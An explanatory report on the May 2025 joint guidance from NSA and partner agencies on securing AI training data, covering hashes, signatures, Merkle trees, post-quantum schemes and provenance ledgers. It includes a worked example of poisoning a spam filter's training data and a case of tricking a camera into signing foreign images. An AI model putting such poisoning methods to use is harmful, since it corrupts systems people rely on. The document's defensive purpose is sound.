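# The May 2025 joint guidance on securing data used to train and operate AI systems

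## The May 2025 guidance: authors, audience and basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples are only as sound as their data, much of which comes from people the systems' builders have never met. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service that also helps to protect military and intelligence networks, joined five other government bodies in publishing advice on how to secure AI data. NSA's 22-page *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten controls and then examines three risks at more length: the data supply chain, through which an organisation takes in data that others collected; data that someone has maliciously modified, or "poisoned"; and data drift, in which the data a running system receives comes to differ over time from its training data.

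The National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center announced the guidance on 22 May 2025 (NSA, 2025). Its American co-authors were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The other co-authors were the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

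No Canadian agency co-signed the May 2025 guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had co-signed the April 2024 advice that the guidance builds on, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It also joined the March 2026 guidance on AI supply chains, according to its own *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

The agencies write mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and they name four groups: the defence industrial base (the firms that supply the US military), owners of national security systems, US civilian federal agencies, and owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the advice depends on organisations outside these groups, since only Wikipedia's operators can change how it takes snapshots and only the developer of a large model can attest to what went into it. In such cases,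 a defence contractor can do little except choose its suppliers carefully and ask them for evidence.

The guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* "encouraged" the four groups to review the sheet and implement its practices, and NSA's announcement uses the same verb. The sheet uses "must" fairly often but sets no deadline, reporting duty or penalty.

### How data shapes a model

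A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters; a large language model has billions of them. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but the final values come out of the training data. The computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output lies from the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, one training step replaces the parameters θ with

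θ − η · (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the desired output and ℓ the error on that example. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, n is the number of examples in the step, and η is a small step size. Every example contributes one term to the sum, so anyone who can add, remove or change examples has some influence over the parameters without touching the code.

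The six agencies point out that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Suppose a simple spam filter flags any message with more links than a threshold, which it sets at the midpoint between the average link counts of legitimate messages and spam in its training data. Three legitimate messages with 0, 1 and 2 links average 1, and three spam messages with 5, 6 and 7 links average 6, so the threshold is 3.5. An attacker then adds three messages to the training data, each with 9 links and the label "legitimate". When the filter is retrained, the legitimate average rises to 5 and the threshold to 5.5, so a spam message with 5 links now gets through. A review of the filter's code would find nothing wrong, because the code hasn't changed.

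Developers of large models usually train them in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes the most data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as a hospital's reports, to suit the model to a particular task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to their own tasks in these ways. Because each stage changes the model's parameters, the agencies ask organisations to authenticate the data used in pretraining, fine-tuning and any other later training.

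Many of the intended readers will join this chain near its end. A contractor that fine-tunes a foundation model on 5,000 of its own documents may protect those documents perfectly and still start from parameters that were partly set by unknown web pages. The agencies warn that inaccurate material can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one. User feedback that flows back into a model after training also acts as new training data, and the agencies want organisations to protect it to the same standard.

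### Data security, data integrity and accuracy

The agencies take their definition of data security from the US intelligence community's *Data Management Lexicon*, which defines it as the ability to protect data "from unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". Under this definition, an intruder breaches data security by copying a training set or by changing its labels.

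The lexicon's definition of data integrity has two parts. The broad part is "the degree to which data can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformity with an organisation's rules on how data items relate to each other. The narrower part is the degree to which it can be verified that no person or "NPE" (non-person entity, such as a program) has unexpectedly changed data in transit. Software can check for changes since a stated moment, but a false article that nobody has edited since publication would pass that check.

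Accuracy is thus a separate property, which the agencies also treat as a security matter. They want training data to be free of tampering, malicious content, and unintentional duplicates and anomalies. This goes further than their own definition of data security, which covers only "unauthorized" actions and so excludes an honest labelling mistake by an authorised employee.

The scope is wider because a wrong entry in a training set helps set parameters that the model then applies to every later input, whether someone added the entry deliberately or by mistake. In a conventional database, a wrong entry spoils only the queries that return it. On the web page of its Super Intelligence Security Center, which issued the guidance, NSA describes the field as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and a model can learn the wrong thing without an attacker.

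Still, it helps to know whether bad data comes from an attacker or from an annotator's mistakes, because only the attacker adapts to defences. Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the supply-chain guidance that the agency revised with seven partners in March 2026, makes this distinction more clearly. The agencies match each risk to entries in a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), except for low-quality and biased data, which they say is not an intentional attack.

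### Six stages and ten controls

The guidance divides an AI system's life into six stages, taken from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and assigns some or all of the three risks to each stage.

| Stage | Examples of the security work suggested | Risks assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan & Design | Threat modelling, privacy by design | Supply chain |
| 2. Collect & Process Data | Integrity checks, access controls, anonymisation | Supply chain, malicious modification |
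| 3. Build & Use Model | Protection from tampering, secure training environments | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| 4. Verify & Validate | Adversarial testing, validation of data integrity | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| 5. Deploy & Use | Strict access controls, monitoring for anomalous behaviour | Supply chain, malicious modification, drift |
| 6. Operate & Monitor | Regular audits, incident planning, secure deletion | Supply chain, malicious modification, drift |

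Supply-chain risk applies to all six stages. The risk of malicious modification begins once there is data to modify, and the risk of drift begins once the system receives live input. An organisation that buys a finished model may never carry out the second and third stages itself, but it inherits any problems from them.

The guidance then lists the ten controls separately. The agencies do not rank them or match them to the stages, so a reader with a limited budget has to work out which to adopt first.

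| Control | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Prefer authoritative sources; log where data came from and what happened to it in a signed, append-only ledger |
| 2. Integrity in storage and transport | Compare checksums and cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal a change in the data |
| 3. Digital signatures | Sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision, using quantum-resistant standards |
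| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Adopt a "zero trust" design, which grants no user or device automatic trust, and process data in hardware-isolated secure enclaves |
| 5. Classification and access control | Sort data by sensitivity; in general, classify a system's output at the level of its input |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing |
| 7. Secure storage | Use certified devices that comply with NIST's standard for cryptographic modules |
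| 8. Privacy-preserving techniques | Mask personal details, add calibrated noise, or train across separate datasets without pooling them |
| 9. Secure deletion | Erase drives by an approved method before reusing or retiring them |
| 10. Continuing risk assessment | Reassess risks regularly under NIST's frameworks |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* that these practices are not specific to AI and could secure sensitive data in many contexts. That is largely right. Overwriting a disk, for example, works the same way whether it held payroll records or training images. The exceptions are details within the controls, such as the call to sign fine-tuning data or the rule on classifying a model's output. Most of the advice specific to machine learning comes later, in the discussion of the three risks, which covers expired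 web domains, poisoned examples and models that become outdated.

### The sources behind it

In a closing notice, the agencies state that they used generative AI "carefully and responsibly" in developing the guidance and that its authors remain responsible for its accuracy. They do not specify which tool they used or for which passages.

The list of works cited has 34 entries but only 33 distinct documents, because entries 4 and 21 are the same NIST publication, with the wrong number in entry 21. Half of the entries are NIST publications, which fits the ten controls, since most of them amount to advice to follow an existing standard. A reader who wants the full procedure for erasing a drive or configuring an encrypted connection can find it in the cited document.

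The guidance gives less support for its claims about attacks. The agencies attribute the threats to web-scale datasets (training sets of millions or billions of items gathered from the internet) to "2023 investigations by various industry professionals", but they cite only one paper, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. One good paper can be enough to show that an attack is feasible, but it is less useful for judging how often anyone attempts the attack, or whether prices and defences from 2023 still held two years later.

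One reference does not support its claim. In the pages on drift, the agencies write that building a data management framework into an AI system from the beginning is essential to its integrity and security, and they cite entry 31. That entry is NIST's recommendation on stateful hash-based signature schemes, a standard for one family of digital signatures. The advice is reasonable, but anyone who needs to justify a data management programme to an auditor will need another source.

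### Later guidance and a renamed centre

The agencies do not appear to have revised the guidance since publishing it. The original is labelled "Ver. 1.0", and the Australian government's copy of NSA (2025) lists 23 May 2025 as both the publication date and the date of the last update.

The March 2026 guidance is a separate, broader document that covers the whole supply chain of an AI system. The Australian Signals Directorate first published it on 16 October 2025 and reissued it on 5 March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NSA is the only American signatory; CISA and the FBI, which both signed the May 2025 guidance, did not sign this one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the new edition's additions, which include advice to quarantine and test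 outside data before internal use and to test whether models perform as expected.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover data, models, software, hardware and third-party services, and for most risks they give a question that an organisation can ask itself or a vendor. They also discuss risks that the May 2025 guidance does not, such as malicious code hidden in a downloaded model file. For conventional data protection, they refer readers to the earlier document, "AI data security".

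In a short case study, they also write that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training ...". If they mean the May 2025 guidance, it only weakly supports the claim. The six agencies wrote there that malicious actors use data poisoning and called two of its forms viable threats, but described no actual incident.

The NSA centre behind the guidance is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name NSA (2026) used in a press release of 20 October. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the official term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some federal agencies still write "AI", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The centre's new name matches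 the order's wording, but it is unclear whether the order prompted the change.

The centre's place within NSA may also change. It belongs to the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and in September 2026 NSA began a rapid reorganisation that will create separate "mission centers" for cybersecurity and AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the Collaboration Center's future was still unclear.

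## Hashes and digital signatures: detecting changed data

A program can test whether a dataset has changed by checking the data against a short code computed earlier. Controls 2 and 3 of the guidance rely on this method. Checksums, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures are all codes of this kind, but they prove different things.

### What each code proves

A checksum is a small number calculated from data with simple arithmetic to catch accidental changes. Suppose a file holds five labels, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the checksum is their sum, 3. If a disk fault turns a 0 into a 1, the sum becomes 4, which reveals the fault. But if an attacker turns one 0 into a 1 and one 1 into a 0, the sum stays at 3. Real checksums are better, and the 32-bit code in ZIP files misses random corruption only about once in 4.3 billion cases. It still gives no protection against an attacker, who can easily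 calculate which few bytes to change to restore the old value.

A cryptographic hash resists that kind of adjustment. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns data of any length into 256 bits, and even a tiny change in the data produces a very different hash. Adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its hash from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25. To get a changed dataset through a check, an outsider would have to find a second file with the same hash as the original, which would take far more attempts than any computer could make.

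A dishonest curator has an easier task, because they can design two files with the same hash, a clean one for reviewers and a poisoned one for customers. With SHA-256, this would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. Researchers produced such pairs for the older MD5 function in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, so neither is safe against a dishonest curator.

A hash doesn't show who computed it. If a dataset and its hash sit on the same web server, an intruder can replace both, and the new hash will match the new data. A digital signature closes this gap with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. In simplified form:

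σ = Sign(private key, H(D))

Verify(public key, H(D), σ) = true or false

Here D is the dataset, H(D) its hash and σ the signature. A change to D changes H(D), so verification fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a new σ that passes. Whoever checks the signature still has to get the right public key by a route an intruder doesn't control. For this, NSA and its partners encourage using trusted certificate authorities, organisations that vouch that a public key belongs to a named holder.

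| Code | Reveals accidental change | Reveals deliberate change | Shows who approved the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Almost always | No | No |
| Cryptographic hash | Yes | Yes, if the original hash comes from a safe place | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | Yes | Yes, the holder of the private key |

### From ingestion to the training run

In the earlier spam filter example, the team reviews the six training messages for malicious or inaccurate material before storing them. NSA recommends signing the data at the same point, when it is ingested. The team writes the messages out in a fixed order and format, because the same records in a different order would produce a different hash. It then hashes the result, adds a name, version number and date, and signs everything together.

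A month later an analyst corrects a wrong label. The original message keeps its signature, and the analyst stores the corrected message as a new entry, describes the change, and signs a record that contains both the old hash and the new one. An auditor can trace any version back to the first. The agencies want the same process when someone resizes, crops or flips an image and keeps the result. Temporary alterations during training need no entry.

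Before retraining the filter, the training program runs three checks. It confirms that the certificate is valid and belongs to someone authorized to approve the data, that the signature matches, and that the data still produces the signed hash. The agencies mention only a "certificate check" on the database. Taken literally, that would establish who owns the key, but a changed dataset could still pass. The program should also compare version numbers, because an attacker who can't forge a signature could still supply an old version with a genuine one, such as a version from before the team removed some poisoned messages.

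If an intruder adds the three messages with 9 links each, the nine messages no longer produce the signed hash. NSA advises organisations in this position to abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications. This rule is strict, because an expired certificate or a single corrupted byte will also stop the run, and an intruder can disrupt training by flipping one bit. It still makes sense for an organisation's own database, where an unexplained change suggests that somebody got in and may have altered other things. For files downloaded from lists of web addresses, the agencies ask only that the downloader discard the items that fail, and many web images fail a hash check for reasons other than tampering.

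A large training run can last for weeks, and a hash check on the first day can't detect later changes to data that the program hasn't yet read from disk. Checking each portion as the program loads it would be safer, but a single hash of the whole dataset can't verify one portion without the rest.

### Merkle trees and a billion records

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this problem with hashes of hashes. With four records, the curator first hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. The curator then joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, and finally hashes the two results together:

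h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The root depends on every record, so a signature on the root covers all four. To check record 3 alone, a data consumer needs the record, h₄, h₁₂ and the signed root. The consumer hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. A careful design also adds different prefixes to records and joined hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

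Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Thirty levels can hold 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so a proof that one record belongs to a set of a billion needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The guidance cites two NIST standards for quantum-resistant signatures. FIPS 204 defines a scheme called ML-DSA, and FIPS 205 defines one called SLH-DSA, each in several sizes. Both produce signatures much longer than the 64 bytes of a typical elliptic-curve signature, the kind in common use today. That length is a strong reason to use Merkle trees, which the guidance doesn't mention.

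| What the curator signs | Bytes per signature | Signatures for a billion records |
|---|---|---|
| Each record, elliptic curve (not quantum-resistant) | 64 | 64 GB |
| Each record, ML-DSA-44 (smallest in FIPS 204) | 2,420 | 2.42 TB |
| Each record, ML-DSA-87 (largest in FIPS 204) | 4,627 | 4.63 TB |
| Each record, SLH-DSA-128s (smallest in FIPS 205) | 7,856 | 7.86 TB |
| Each record, SLH-DSA-256f (largest in FIPS 205) | 49,856 | 49.9 TB |
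| One Merkle root, ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 4,627 bytes |

If the records are short texts of 500 bytes, the dataset takes up 500 GB, and individual ML-DSA-87 signatures would take up nine times as much. At a tenth of a millisecond each, making a billion signatures would occupy one processor core for about 28 hours. The Merkle tree needs about two billion hashes, which fill 64 GB if the curator stores them all. Individual elliptic-curve signatures would need about the same storage as the tree, so the tree saves space mainly because quantum-resistant signatures are so long.

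The stored tree also speeds up the audit that follows a failed check. After rehashing the data, the auditor compares the new tree with the old one from the root down, following the branch that differs. If one record among a billion was altered, this search takes about 30 steps.

One advantage of signing every record separately is that different people can approve different records. A team can get most of this benefit by giving each person's batch its own small tree and signature.

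### Why the signatures should resist quantum computers

RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two main kinds in use, depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard to reverse. An ordinary computer would take far too long to derive the private key from the public key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could derive the key quickly. An attacker with one could compute a curator's private key and sign anything in the curator's name. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the remedy, a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms run on ordinary hardware.

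An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, but can't go back and forge the signature that a training program checked last year. Signed datasets are still at risk because they stay in use for so long. Suppose an organisation reuses a 2025 archive in 2035, and by then attackers can compute the private key that signed it. A valid signature would then no longer distinguish the original from an altered copy. The organisation can prevent this by adding a quantum-resistant signature while the old one is still secure. If it built a Merkle tree with a modern hash function, it needs only one new signature, over the root, because quantum computers weaken hash functions much less than they weaken RSA or elliptic curves.

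The two standards also use different mathematics. The security of ML-DSA depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on the security of a hash function, so a method for solving the lattice problems would not break it, but its signatures are longer.

The agencies cite both standards without choosing between them, but national security systems must follow NSA's list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the only general-purpose signature scheme CNSA 2.0 allows is ML-DSA, in its largest size. Using SLH-DSA in a national security system would therefore follow the guidance but break NSA's rules.

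### The warnings of December 2026

When the agencies published the guidance, the case for switching to quantum-resistant signatures depended on the prospect of a quantum computer larger than any yet built. On 2 December 2026, NSA advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement that day with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

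Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They have not disclosed their methods or named any algorithms. Both have moved up their own switch, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

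Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are weaker. NSA wants operators to look for certain algorithms, and Valsorda infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts this because NSA's earlier rules already specified the larger P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list would look the same without a new attack. Hurst is right that the list can't settle the question. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken, though this evidence is second-hand. Schneier adds that to cryptographers, "broken" can mean only that an attack is faster than it should be.

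If ordinary computers can attack P-256, forging some dataset signatures may not require a quantum computer. Valsorda therefore thinks the work on quantum-resistant authentication, which includes signatures, should be done now.

AI has also helped find a weakness in one of the proposed replacement schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme that no production system uses. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that this makes it very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

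On 30 November the company published theoretical results on lattices, the basis of ML-DSA. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the company wrote that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards.

A curator with a Merkle tree can hedge against this doubt by signing the root twice, once with ML-DSA-87 and once with SLH-DSA-256s, whose signatures take 29,792 bytes. Together, the two signatures add about 34 kilobytes to a dataset of any size. An attacker would have to break both schemes to fool someone who checks both signatures.

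The official deadlines allow more time than the warnings suggest. Matishak and Martin report that, under an executive order from June 2026, high-value assets and high-impact systems must have quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, and federal agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole switch. Soghoian notes that NIST plans a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that national security systems also face a CNSA 2.0 deadline on 1 January.

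Datasets should be among the easier things to convert. NSA worries most about firmware signatures and other checks fixed in hardware, which an owner may be unable to update after purchase. A dataset's owner can sign it again if the storage system and the training software accept the new format. Many organisations will have to wait for their cloud provider to support it. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are among the eight companies that backed the government's call.

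### Data poisoned before anyone signed it

Even a perfect signature scheme with an unstolen key cannot detect data that was bad before it was first hashed. Suppose the attacker's three messages were already in the spam filter's training set when the team first hashed it. The team signs all nine messages, and the hash matches when the training program recomputes it, but the threshold still rises from 3.5 links to 5.5. Verification only compares the data with an earlier copy, which was also poisoned.

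In their March 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state explicitly that checksums, hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover modifications made before publication. The May 2025 guidance only implies this limit. NSA asks organisations to review a dataset's content "as much as possible" before ingesting it and to sign it as part of that process, so the signature can be no more reliable than the review.

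In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code into the build system of SolarWinds, a US software company. The company had signed the affected updates as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers had installed them. The signature was genuine and probably made the updates look safer than they were.

A signature helps once someone discovers poisoned data. It establishes exactly which records the dataset contained when the curator approved it, so investigators can look for the cause before the approval. Anyone who recorded the signed root for each training run can also immediately identify the models trained on the poisoned version.

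### Stolen keys and insiders

An attacker who steals a private key can sign poisoned data, and the signature check will pass. In 2022 thieves took two code-signing keys from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and criminals used them to sign malware. The certificates for both keys had expired, yet Windows still loaded drivers signed with those keys.

Keeping the signing key in a hardware module prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the connected computer can still use the module to sign data. The owner can revoke a stolen key, but must then decide which earlier signatures to trust. A thief can write any date into a signature, so only a timestamp from an independent service can distinguish the owner's signatures from later forgeries. An organisation therefore needs to collect these timestamps before a theft occurs.

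Insiders can sign malicious changes with their own keys. In 2024 a software engineer discovered malicious code in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A maintainer known as Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the project's trust and then signed the compromised releases with a legitimate key. NSA tells organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment they ingest it. Its rule that people sign their own revisions makes an insider easier to identify afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the change. To prevent it, organisations could set the training program to reject any revision that two people haven't signed. This would still fail if the two colluded or the second signed without checking the revision.

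The rule about personal signatures also fits poorly with how teams prepare large datasets. Most changes to a billion records come from programs that filter, resize or relabel them, and nobody signs each batch by hand. If the program holds a key and signs automatically, its signature shows that the data passed through the program, so someone who has tampered with the program gets valid signatures on its output.

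### Signing datasets and models in practice

Many dataset publishers provide hashes at most. PyTorch's torchvision library, for instance, checks many of the standard image datasets it downloads against MD5 hashes stored in its code. This detects corruption, and it still detects a file swapped by an outsider, because nobody has a practical way to make a different file that matches an existing MD5 hash. It doesn't identify a signer, and it is weak against a curator who prepared two versions with the same hash in advance.

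Signing is more advanced for models than for training data. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool it developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file. The same procedure would work for a folder of training data. NVIDIA uses the format to sign models it publishes in its catalogue.

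By default the tool uses Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a key pair's certificate, which is valid for about ten minutes. It also records the signing in a public log, which is a Merkle tree. A thief would have to take over the account instead of stealing a key, and the account's owner could find the false signature in the log. When OpenSSF released the tool, however, Sigstore's standard software created those key pairs on P-256, the curve at the centre of the December 2026 speculation.

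The downloader also has to run the check and know whose signature to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend hashes and signatures for models as well as data, along with a registry of the specific versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved.

They also suggest reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from its published components and compare the result with a checksum. This is hard for a full training run because graphics processors often add numbers in a slightly different order each time. Even without tampering, two runs on identical data can produce slightly different parameters, and therefore completely different hashes. So even if a developer signs both a dataset and a model, others may have no practical way to confirm that the model was trained on that dataset.

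## Provenance: recording where data came from and who vouches for it

Hashes and signatures compare data with an earlier copy, so they cannot protect against data that was bad from the start. An organisation needs provenance to do that, meaning a record of each item's origin and later changes, as recommended in the first of the ten controls.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People often confuse provenance with integrity, authenticity and truth. Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that data has not changed unexpectedly. Authenticity means that it comes from the source named on it, and truth means that its content is correct.

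Suppose a company collects chest X-rays labeled "pneumonia" or "healthy", and every scan carries the name of the same city hospital. Each scan below has exactly one of the four properties.

| Scan | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Integrity: its hash matches the one the company stored last year | An anonymous forum user supplied it with no history, a made-up hospital name and the wrong label |
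| B | Provenance: a complete log traces it to an image generator | The hospital never made it, the patient in the label doesn't exist, and a disk fault has since altered the file |
| C | Authenticity: the hospital really did make it | The radiologist misread it, nobody recorded how it reached the company, and someone later cropped it without permission |
| D | Truth: its label is correct | An unknown person changed the label without leaving a record, and the scan comes from a different hospital |

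A company that trains a diagnostic model mostly wants its data to be true, and provenance is useful as evidence of that. A reviewer who read scan B's log would discard the scan, but scan A's matching hash might reassure the reviewer without good reason.

### How a provenance ledger works

NSA recommends a signed database with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes". People can add entries to such a ledger but can't edit or remove them. To enforce this, the software chains the entries together with hashes:

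cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, cᵢ₋₁ is the previous chain value, H is a hash function, and cᵢ is the new chain value, which the ledger's operator signs. Changing an entry changes its chain value and every later one.

The agencies ask for "documented changes" but don't list what an entry should contain. For one X-ray, a reasonable set of entries might look like this:

| Entry | Action | Contents |
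|---|---|---|
| 1,041 | Ingest | Source, download address, date, reviewer, hash of the image and label |
| 5,310 | Crop | Parent entry 1,041, coordinates of the part kept, software version, who ran it, new hash |
| 9,872 | Relabel | Parent entry 5,310, old label "healthy", new label "pneumonia", reason, annotator, new hash |

Relabelling doesn't change the pixels, so a hash of the image alone would be the same before and after entry 9,872. The hash therefore has to cover both the image and its label. The company should also keep the earlier versions so an auditor can see what the crop removed.

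Suppose a radiologist later finds that the scan shows healthy lungs. The auditor starts at entry 9,872, follows the parent numbers back, comparing each version with the one before, and finds that the relabelling introduced the error. The auditor then searches forward from there for other affected data. If the same annotator relabelled 600 scans that week, all 600 need to be rechecked, as does any model trained on them. If instead the label was already wrong at entry 1,041, the auditor has to ask the supplier, who may not keep a ledger.

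A ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the person who ingests a scan enters the wrong hospital as its source, that error is then protected from changes along with the rest of the record. The agencies acknowledge that the design also conflicts with any later need to erase data.

### Whether one party can rewrite the history

According to NSA, the ledger "helps ensure that no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". A signed chain doesn't achieve this by itself. If one database administrator controls both the ledger and its signing key, they can alter entry 1,041, recalculate every later chain value and sign them all again. At a tenth of a millisecond per signature, re-signing a million entries takes less than two minutes, and the new chain passes every check.

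An outsider can detect a rewritten history by keeping an old chain value. If a customer saved the value at entry 500,000 last month, the administrator could change the entries up to that point undetected only by finding a different history that produces the same value, which would mean breaking the hash function. The administrator could still rewrite later entries. If the company sends the customer a chain value every day, at most a day's entries remain exposed, and a year of 32-byte values takes less than 12 kilobytes to store.

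The administrator could also keep two ledgers. The auditor sees one in which the company rejected a suspicious batch of scans, while the training program reads another in which the company accepted it. Both chains are valid, so the fraud can go undetected even if the auditor and the program have each saved chain values for months. It will come to light only if someone compares the two sets of saved values.

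Web browsers had a similar problem with the certificates that identify websites. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates that anyone can monitor. Each log is a Merkle tree, so its operator can prove with a short list of hashes that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

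Some logs also use witnesses, outside parties who countersign the latest value after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are five witnesses, and readers accept a value only if four have signed it. Any two groups of four drawn from the five share at least three members, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting histories accepted. With n witnesses and a threshold of k, the operator needs 2k − n dishonest witnesses, so a threshold of three out of five would require only one.

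NSA's claim holds for changes to past entries if outside parties witness the ledger. One person can still openly add a poisoned scan with a plausible source, and the witnesses will countersign the entry because they check only the chain, not the scans. But the guidance doesn't call for outside witnesses, so a contractor could follow the control fully and still have a ledger that its own administrator can rewrite.

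The agencies also seem unsure how mature the technology is. In May 2025 NSA told organisations to adopt lineage tracking. In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including NSA, described it as a method still in development.

### Content credentials and the Nikon case

Content credentials are signed metadata stored inside the media file, so they move with it, unlike a ledger, which stays with the organisation that runs it. They show who made an image, video or recording, with what tools, and how anyone edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera that follows the standard records details such as the device and time, hashes the image and signs the result. An editing program can then add its own signed record that refers back to the camera's.

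Anyone can check the signatures without access to a private database. But the credentials are easy to remove, for instance by taking a screenshot, so their absence proves very little.

NSA recommends content credentials, but cautioned in earlier guidance that the metadata alone doesn't let a consumer determine whether content is "true". For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen displaying an AI-generated picture.

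On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III sign photographs under the C2PA standard, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work needs to be trustworthy. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a user, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Horshack put a memory card from another camera into the Z6 III and used the multiple exposure mode to combine a raw file on the card with a new shot taken with the lens cap on. The new shot was completely black, and the "Light" setting keeps the brighter value at each point, so only the picture from the card remained. The camera signed it, and the signature passed an online verification tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard.

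Horshack then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign that too, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The camera's software had signed pixels that never came through the lens, without anyone breaking the cryptography.

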